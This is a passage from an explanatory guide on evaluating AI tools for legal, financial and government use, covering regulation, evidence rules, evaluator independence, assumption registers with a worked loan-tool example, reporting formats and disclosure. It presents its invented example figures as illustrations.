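These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring and justice. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they take effect on 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to turn terms such as "appropriate" accuracy into procedures that a provider can follow. Deciding what is appropriate involves value choices. Once the EU publishes a reference to a finished standard, a provider that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only that October.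 Without a standard, each provider has to justify its own method, and a supervisor may disagree with that method after the system is on the market.

Even with a finished standard, the Act would let providers of systems for credit scoring, benefits and justice assess those systems themselves, with no outside body involved. National authorities can inspect the documentation and impose fines, but only after the provider has completed its own assessment. For banks, the authority will normally be their financial supervisor. The Act is stricter than American guidance about what providers must document, but it has no direct equivalent of that guidance's effective challenge before release.

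### Machine output as evidence in court

A court gives evaluations an unusually tough audience, because the opposing side has a strong reason to look for weaknesses. Suppose the bank sues the borrower and wants to use the loan tool's finding as evidence. If an expert presents it in a US federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. The bank has to show that each of these is more likely true than not:

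1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested questions for judging reliability, including whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is and whether experts in the field accept it. The vendor's 92% score on a contract benchmark might help meet the third requirement, that the method be reliable. It would do little for the fourth, because the court needs to know whether the tool correctly read the agreement in the case, including its amendments.

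A party can also offer a machine's output without an expert, which leaves the other side with nobody to cross-examine. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would require such output to meet Rule 702's four requirements if they would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The proposal exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

The proposal stalled in 2026 after public comment. Some critics thought judges could already handle the problem under existing rules. Others feared that a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to use experts. The second objection has some merit, because an expert can explain how the tool treats an amended definition, while a validation report covers only the questions anticipated when it was written. But without a rule, a party may try to get output admitted by meeting the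 lower standard for authenticity under Rule 901, for example with evidence that the system produces accurate results. The opposing lawyer then has to persuade the judge to require more.

### Lawyers must check for themselves

Responsibility is much clearer for what lawyers file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A lawyer can't pass that duty to a software company. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had made their position worse by defending the cases after the other side questioned them.

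How much a lawyer has to check depends on the task. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises lawyers to review AI output, including the citations, before submitting it to a court. For summaries of many long contracts, it says a manual review of the whole collection may be unnecessary if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found them accurate.

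This makes the lawyer an evaluator, probably with a small sample. By the rule of three, a tool that summarises 30 contracts without a serious error could still get up to about 10% of similar contracts wrong. That may be acceptable for a first look at a company's old leases, but it would be a poor basis for telling a client that none of 500 contracts contains a particular penalty clause. The opinion sets no minimum sample size, so the lawyer has to choose one and be able to defend it later.

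### Testing by public agencies

US federal agencies have more specific duties. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires them to test a high-impact AI system before using it, under conditions that reflect the outcomes they expect in practice. If the vendor does not give an agency access to the model or its data, the agency must find another way, such as sending its own questions and studying the answers. It must also:

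- assess the system's likely effects, including a review by staff who were not directly involved in developing it
- monitor the system after deployment
- train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight
- offer affected people a way to appeal, where appropriate

Someone in the agency must formally accept the remaining risk. This comes close to the definition of accountability, since it connects a decision to a person and to evidence. Agencies had a year from April 2025 to comply, and are supposed to stop using high-impact systems that don't meet the requirements.

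This process has two weaknesses. The reviewers work for the agency whose project they review, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must explain each waiver in writing and report it to OMB. A claimant whose benefits stop because of a mistranslated letter has no part in the process, and the memorandum itself gives the claimant no right to sue.

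Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes outside scrutiny easier. It requires federal departments to have qualified experts review any system above the lowest impact level, and to publish the review or a plain-language summary before using the system. People who distrust both the department and its experts can then see what the experts examined.

### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

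An evaluation can meet every formal rule and still be too lenient. The most obvious source of pressure is payment, because a testing firm that fails a vendor's tool may lose the vendor as a customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the highest ratings proved far too generous. Commercial incentives can also push scores down, since companies such as Surge AI and Litil Labs may gain customers when existing models look weak.

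A vendor can mislead buyers by publishing only its best result, even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a vendor hires five firms to test a tool that is right 90% of the time, and each firm's result has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest of the five results will be about 92.3% on average, so a buyer who sees only that one gets an inflated figure. Buyers should therefore ask how many evaluations the vendor commissioned, as well as who carried them out.

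Access can matter as much as money. Thomson Reuters let Stanford's researchers test its main research tool only after they had published a report without it, and the largest legal research companies stayed out of Vals AI's comparison in 2025. A company that can refuse access can avoid a bad result or wait until its product improves. Evaluators who depend on continued access also have a reason to be lenient. Buyers are in a better position than academics because they can refuse to sign a contract that does not let them test.

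The right to publish results is often the least visible condition. In the 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt published benchmark results that were unflattering to Oracle's database. Oracle responded with a licence term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other software companies copied the term, which is still called a DeWitt clause. If a vendor of legal or financial AI uses one, each customer may discover the same fault separately, and none can warn the others.

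Full independence has drawbacks too. Outsiders may not know how credit officers work, and a bank's own validation team can see logs and private agreements that no vendor would show an outsider. For the loan tool, the bank could use both its own validators and an outside firm. The board's risk committee, which has no sales or lending target, would hire the firm and pay it a fixed fee whatever the result. The validators would provide the private agreements and explain the work, and the firm would choose the sample and do the grading. The bank's contract with the vendor would allow testing at any time and let the bank share results, with confidential details removed, with its supervisor and other customers. The vendor could comment on the report before the bank acted on it, but could not change the findings.

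## How should evaluators document their assumptions?

Suppose the testing firm reports only that the loan tool catches 99% of breaches. Two years later, a new head of credit wants to use the tool for property loans. The people who ran the test have left. She can't tell whether they included any property loans, which version of the tool they used or who decided what counted as a breach. If her staff run a new test and get 94%, she won't know whether the tool has become worse or the new test is harder.

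An assumption is something that must be true for an evaluation's conclusion to hold, but that the test does not establish. If evaluators leave one out of their report, readers cannot check it or tell whether the result applies to a new case. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) warn that unstated assumptions about the data, the access evaluators had and the conditions for a valid result lead people to misapply evaluations.

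Barnett and Thiergart (2024) take a stricter view in *Declare and Justify*, which is about tests for catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone design a biological weapon. They want regulators to make AI developers publish their assumptions, justify each one and let outside experts review the justifications. Without that, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond the specific tests. They would also halt development if the justifications were inadequate. That would be excessive for a loan tool, but the same reasoning applies. If the bank can't justify its belief that the test agreements resemble current ones, the 99% applies only to the test agreements.

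The bank can't just copy their list, though, because it relies on a different assumption. A test for dangerous abilities assumes that a model failing a practice task would also fail the real one, because the worst mistake is to underestimate the model. The bank's worst mistake is to overestimate its tool, and it assumes that success in the test will carry over to work.

### Eight kinds of assumption

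Evaluators often leave assumptions out because they seem too obvious to write down. A fixed list of kinds makes this less likely, and earlier evaluations supply an example of trouble with each:

| Kind | What the evaluator takes for granted | A case where this went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | People will use the system for the job in the test | Deloitte's client agreed to AI for analysing code, but staff also used it for citations |
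| Users and cases | The people and files resemble those in the test | A judge model rated GPT-5's money advice 5.0 out of 7 for safety, but 3.2 once it knew the user was highly vulnerable |
| Correct answers | The answer key is right and complete | Researchers dropped 24 of 50 τ-bench tasks because of mistakes such as wrong answer keys |
| Metric and threshold | The score reflects the errors that matter | Two tenancy-law systems had similar accuracy, but one had 62 hard failures and the other 17 |
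| Sample | The cases are typical, independent and numerous enough | The 9,622 questions in DROP contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones |
| Grader | Grades are correct and stay comparable | A newer version of a judge model differed from the old one by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale |
| System version and settings | People will use the system that the evaluator tested | One added sentence cut a model's false claims from 34% to 3% |
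| Transfer to real use | Behaviour in the test predicts behaviour at work | Experts rated a trip planner's risk at 0.72 with prepared prompts and 3.06 with real users |

The kinds of assumptions overlap. For example, a test that contains only clean scans has a problem with both its sample and its transfer to real use. It doesn't matter much where the evaluator records this, as long as they record it.

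### What an entry contains

An assumption register is a table with five items for each assumption:

- a statement specific enough to turn out false
- the evidence for it, even if that is "none yet"
- the effect on the conclusion if it is false
- the owner, a named person who has to keep it under review
- the event that forces a review

Evaluators should state each assumption precisely enough that someone could disprove it. "Amended definitions make up about the same share of the test cases as of current breaches" can be checked by counting both, whereas "The test agreements are representative" is too vague to disprove. Before seeing the results, evaluators should also write down what effect a false assumption would have, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that it did not matter.

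*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) asks institutions to state the assumptions that rule out competing explanations. If the bank tests the loan tool on past breaches, some files may still contain the default notice that the bank later sent. An obvious competing explanation for a good result is that the tool could have found the answer in the notice without comparing the clause with the accounts.

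### A register for the loan tool

Suppose the testing firm took 400 past breaches, each from a different agreement, and asked the tool about the broken term. The tool answered "no breach" 4 times, so it missed 1% of the breaches, with a 95% upper bound of about 2.3%. The bank had decided beforehand to accept an upper bound of at most 2.5%. It tested false alarms and referrals separately. The proposed conclusion is that the tool misses fewer than 2.5% of breaches when credit officers use it to read company loans. As before, the tool's figures are all invented.

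| Assumption | Evidence | Effect if false | Owner | Event that forces a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended use:** officers use the tool for a first reading and decide themselves what the bank does | Credit policy; the tool has no power to freeze a credit line | No test covers the harm from automatic action, so the approval lapses | Head of credit | Anyone proposes a new use |
| **Users and cases:** officers ask in English about one term of a company loan | 600 questions from the trial period | The result does not apply to other questions | Head of credit operations | More than 5% of a month's questions are of another kind |
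| **Correct answers:** the bank's files identify nearly all past breaches | Lawyers reread 200 files marked "no breach" and found no breach | The hardest breaches are missing from the test, so the true miss rate is higher | Head of validation | Anyone discovers an old breach that officers overlooked |
| **Metric and threshold:** a missed breach costs about $50,000 on average | Losses in 30 past cases | The bank may need a stricter limit than 2.5% | Head of credit | The average loan grows by a quarter, or one miss costs over $200,000 |
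| **Sample:** amended definitions make up the same share of test cases as of current breaches, within 5 percentage points | None yet; a count is due in three months | Report amended and unamended agreements separately, and approve only a group that passes | Head of validation | The count shows a larger gap |
| **Grader:** the grading program reads every answer correctly | A validator regraded 100 answers by hand and found no difference | Regrade all 400; one more miss would put the upper bound at 2.6% | Testing firm's project lead | Someone changes the program or disputes a grade |
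| **Version and settings:** officers use the version that the firm tested | The vendor's signed record of the model, prompts, search and 98.5% cut-off | The result describes a different system | Tool's owner in the IT department | The vendor announces a change, or a monthly check finds one |
| **Transfer:** the test files contain nothing that gives away the answer | Staff removed default notices and later letters; a second person checked 50 files | The tool may have read the answer, so the firm must repeat the test | Head of validation | Anyone finds such a document in a test file |
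| **Transfer:** the tool does as well on live questions as in the test | A three-month trial alongside officers | The 2.5% limit holds only under test conditions | Head of credit | A weekly recheck finds a missed breach |

The register also shows where the evidence is weak. By the rule of three, finding no unnoticed breaches in 200 files is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. About 2% of the bank's questions concern a known breach, so there could be almost as many unnoticed breaches as known ones. The bank might reasonably pay its lawyers to reread more files before it worries about the grading program.

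Three months later, the validation team finishes its count, and the assumption about the sample turns out to be false. Amended definitions were involved in 35% of the past year's breaches, but only 10% of the test cases. The testing firm had drawn its cases from the electronic archive, which holds mostly newer loans, and borrowers and banks have had less time to amend those. All four misses concerned amended definitions:

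| Agreements | Test cases | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions unamended | 360 | 0 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Definitions amended | 40 | 4 | 10% | 21% |

With the current mix of agreements, the estimated miss rate is 0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 0% = 3.5%. In a year with 200 breaches, the bank should expect to miss 7 instead of 2, at a cost of $350,000 instead of $100,000.

The bank must therefore limit its conclusion to agreements with unamended definitions, and officers go back to reading the others themselves. The bank can rely on the 0.8% because it decided to separate the two groups before it saw any errors. If it had searched afterwards for a group of agreements without a miss, it would almost certainly have found one, and that result would have meant little.

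The narrower conclusion also assumes that staff can tell which agreements have amended definitions before they use the tool. If the bank's records show only that an agreement was amended, and not what changed, it is safer not to use the tool on any amended agreement. In either case, the register needs another row to record what staff are assumed to know about amendments.

### What to fix before testing and what to report after

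Researchers in many fields register their plans in advance so that readers can tell a planned analysis from one chosen to suit the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) considers this best practice for AI evaluations too. It defines the practice as writing, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before connecting the model to be tested. The plan need not be public; a bank, for example, could send a dated copy to its internal auditors.

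| Fix before testing | Report afterwards |
|---|---|
| The claim that the test should support | Whether the evidence supports it or only a narrower one |
| The sample, and valid reasons for leaving a case out | Every excluded case, with the reason |
| The number of runs, and what counts as a failed run | Every failed or repeated run |
| The serious errors and the threshold | Any change, who approved it, and the result under the old threshold |
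| The grader and the rubric | Disputed grades and changes to the rubric |
| The system's version and settings | Every configuration that the evaluator tried, including those it dropped |

A few exclusions can reverse the bank's decision. Suppose the testing firm had left out 15 badly scanned agreements, and the tool had missed 3 of the breaches in them. With these included, the tool would have missed 7 of 415, and the upper bound would have been 3.2%, over the limit. Leaving them out would be fair if staff always rescan poor copies before they use the tool, but readers can judge that only if they know about the exclusion.

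Evaluators should be equally open about their thresholds. An upper bound of 2.3% passes a limit of 2.5% but fails a limit of 2%. If the bank had raised its limit from 2% to 2.5% after seeing the result, a report that mentioned only the final limit would be misleading, even though every number in it was correct.

Evaluators may have good reasons to change their plans, such as a rubric that fails to cover an unexpected answer or a prompt that confuses the model. NAAIMES recommends that they record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also make such changes using data kept separate from the final test. NAAIMES suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, and calls mixing these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

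The percentages are a rule of thumb and would not suit the bank well. If it had 500 past breaches, the final test would contain 100 to 150 of them, and even a result with no errors would leave an upper bound of 2% to 3% on the error rate. A bank that needs to rule out rare errors should keep most of its cases for the final test. NAAIMES notes that the absolute size of a set usually matters more than its percentage.

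### What the reporting formats cover

Several research groups have designed overlapping forms for reporting evaluations. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and presents a format for briefly summarizing one model's results. Eval Factsheets instead describe a test, using 27 questions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the circumstances of an audit, such as who carried it out and who paid for it. In June 2026, the similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a website that combines published results from many sources into one record with 28 fields.

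The table compares these four with the best-practice document that NAAIMES published in July 2026. A dash means the format has no dedicated field or advice.

| Field | EvalCards | Eval Factsheets | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and settings | Prompting method for each score | Full procedure | Left to guidance on each type of test | Yes, with a warning if basic settings are missing | Yes, in detail |
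| Grader | Metric only | Type of judge | Left to guidance on each type of test | Judge's set-up, if a model did the grading | Rubric, and a check against human grades |
| Assumptions | — | Partly, as known limitations | Yes, for every part of the audit | Partly, as known limitations | Partly, as limits of the benchmark |
| Evaluator's identity and interests | Names outside assessors | Names the test's creators | Expertise, selection and pay | Developer or outside party | — |
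| When the result expires | — | Partly, as known limitations | Yes | Whether the model or benchmark is still current | — |
| Registered plan | — | — | — | Link to the plan | Recommended |
| Way to challenge a claim | Form, responsible team and deadlines | — | Contact details and corrections | — | — |

Audit Cards come closest to an assumption register. They also include when a result becomes obsolete, such as after substantial further training of the model. Eval Factsheets usefully list unsuitable uses. The example for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, advises against using it to judge the quality of production code, because it does not test style, documentation or security. None of the formats requires evaluators to name an owner for each assumption or decide what happens if it fails. An evaluator could add a register to any of them and use LLJ Cards for the details of a judge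 model.

NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance for technical staff rather than a form to fill in. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The NAAIMES document still cites it as a draft, and NIST appears not to have finalised it by early December.

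NAAIMES builds on that draft. An evaluator who follows its advice will keep full logs and record the model's version and provider and the exact version of the test code. The evaluator will also define in advance what the test measures, which limits what anyone can claim from it. NAAIMES leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so it offers no method for deciding, for example, whether to approve a loan tool with 4 misses in 400.

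### How much evaluators disclose

Evaluators are commonly advised to disclose their assumptions, but they often don't. Staufer and colleagues scored 25 works on AI evaluation and auditing, and 23 of them made reporting assumptions a central recommendation. They then read 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Only 12 mentioned their assumptions, and none did so comprehensively. Only three described how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and none stated when its results would become obsolete.

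The Evaluation Cards website gives a much larger but cruder picture. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

| What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Basic settings needed to repeat a test | At least one missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Temperature | Missing for 93.9% |
| Plan and limits for tests of agents | Missing for 100% |
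| Documentation of each benchmark | 10.7% complete at the median |
| Number of parties reporting a model's result on a benchmark | Only one in 98.2% of cases |
| Agreement when several organisations reported the same metric | Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases |

Developers documented fewer of their basic settings than outside evaluators did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had reported results, outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these settings on average, and developers supplied none.

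Some of these figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. The website imports most of its data automatically and matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a description, so a benchmark documented well elsewhere could still get a low score. The field for a registered plan was empty for every benchmark, but some evaluators do register their plans, as the Stanford researchers did before testing legal research tools. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, and scores from two properly run tests with 100 questions each can easily differ by that much. The missing settings are harder to excuse, because an evaluator can report a temperature in a few words.

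### Wording a claim

Most people will read an evaluation's conclusion but not its register, so the conclusion should state the most important limits. Research papers often fail to do this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) analysed 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 18.4% of the full papers they could check give the date of the evaluation, and only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models state whether the reasoning mode was on.

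In an example Gringras and Salahshoor invented, researchers test GPT-4o mini on medical diagnosis without reasoning, tools or web search, and conclude in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails, and a doctor who reads only the abstract and the headline can't tell how little the researchers tested. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit shows that readers often can't tell which systems a conclusion covers. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so the audit does not show how many of the conclusions are false.

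A good claim includes the system and version, the task, the cases, the result with its uncertainty, and the date. Its verb should describe only what happened in the test, as "missed" does, because "cannot detect" is a claim about every future attempt.

| Too wide | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| AI can check loan agreements. | In October 2026, version 3.2 of the tool missed 4 of 400 past breaches at one bank. |
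| The tool is 99% accurate. | The tool caught or referred 99% of the known breaches in the test. Its false alarms need a separate figure. |
| The tool never misses a breach in an unamended agreement. | It missed none of 360. A true miss rate of up to 0.8% would be compatible with this. |
| Officers make better decisions with the tool. | The firm tested the tool alone, so the effect on officers' decisions is unknown. |

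Evaluators should also include uncertainty in their claims. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation.

A claim can also be too narrow. "The tool missed 4 of these 400 breaches" is indisputable, but the head of credit has to decide about next year's agreements. The evaluator should state the wider conclusion and the main assumption it depends on, such as "We expect a miss rate below 2.5%, provided that amended definitions are as rare in current breaches as in the test." A reader who knows the loan book could then have spotted the problem with that assumption at once.

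### Paperwork without scrutiny

The most serious objection to these formats is that people will fill in the forms and nobody will read them. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers, who are short of time and technical knowledge, tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. Staufer and colleagues also concede that readers can't easily verify what an auditor discloses. None of the four formats comes with a trial showing that it improves evaluations or decisions, and a neat register could even make a weak test look rigorous.

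Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes the same danger in its discussion of NIST's newer draft framework for testing AI systems. It argues that compliance staff should ask whether the organisation learned what it needed to know from the evaluation, rather than aim to show that the system "passed" testing. Legal duties to keep documents, such as those in the EU AI Act, do not guarantee that anyone asks this question.

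The best remedy is probably to attach consequences to the register. In the loan example, the count of amended definitions had an owner, a deadline and an agreed effect, so the bank could not record the result and do nothing. An independent challenger could also choose the two or three most important assumptions and try to disprove them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends more intensive review when the evidence is harder to judge or the consequences are more severe. The challenger needs tools that don't require programming skills. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-FACETS* that most evaluation software excludes the compliance officers and subject experts responsible for oversight, and they offer an open-source alternative that runs in a browser.

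A register also cannot contain an assumption that nobody thought of. This was the main concern of US civil rights groups that commented on NIST's draft. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) had tried out the guidance on language models that recommend homes to buyers, testing for racial bias and steering (directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race). NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, reports that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators chose what to measure. If evaluators leave discrimination out at that stage, they can follow every later instruction and still miss it.

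The groups asked NIST to recommend higher standards for uses such as lending, housing and criminal justice, including:

- tests for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes
- results broken down by characteristics such as race, sex and disability
- monitoring after deployment, with a plan for replacing a judge model that its provider withdraws
- human checks alongside automated scoring
- advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm

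They also wanted legal and compliance staff to help define the objectives. NFHA is an advocacy organisation, and the letter gives no figures from its test, but NFHA's own experience supports the request for human checks. Manual checks of the raw data revealed hallucinations and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. For the loan tool, a lawyer who joined the planning might have added a tenth assumption, that the tool makes no more mistakes about small family firms than about large companies.

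### Leaks and costs

Full disclosure can damage the evaluation. If the bank publishes its test questions, vendors may train on them, and if it publishes the agreements, it breaks its duty of confidentiality to borrowers. Publishing the register is also risky, because a borrower who learns that the tool misreads amended definitions might ask for an amendment to hide a breach.

ISED recommends tiered disclosure, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. Evaluators can withhold a sensitive dataset but describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. Withholding a few questions is not enough to prevent contamination, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. For the loan tool, the tiers might look like this:

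| Audience | What the bank shares | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The claim, method, uncertainty, main limits and any conflicts of interest | Agreements, test questions and weaknesses that a borrower could exploit |
| Supervisor | The full register, the logs and a sample of test cases | Client details that the supervisor does not need |
| Vendor | The type of each error, with an invented example | The test questions, unless the bank replaces them afterwards |

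ISED points out that developers may need detailed findings to fix a system. The bank can give the vendor the four missed cases but must then replace them in the test.

Client data can also leak during the test. If the bank uses another company's judge model to grade explanations, it sends that company the text of its agreements. Lucas and colleagues note that EU data protection law requires a formal agreement before an organisation passes personal data to an outside processor. Their tool calculates simple text-comparison scores on the user's server, but its judge-model scores depend on outside services. The bank could avoid sending out the text by running an open-weight judge on its own computers.

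Small evaluators can fairly object that documentation takes time away from testing. NAAIMES leaves open which of its practices an evaluator with few resources should put first. Reuel and colleagues try to reduce the work by filling in fields automatically from existing sources, and they accept incomplete cards. However, automation helps mainly with facts such as the model's name and score, and it can't find assumptions that the evaluators never wrote down.

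A small firm could write full entries only for the assumptions that would reverse its conclusion if they were false. In the loan example, the sample would get a full entry, because the tool's weakness with amended definitions mattered more than anything else in the test. The exact cost of a missed breach would probably need only one line in the register, since the bank would keep the tool whether that cost was $40,000 or $60,000.
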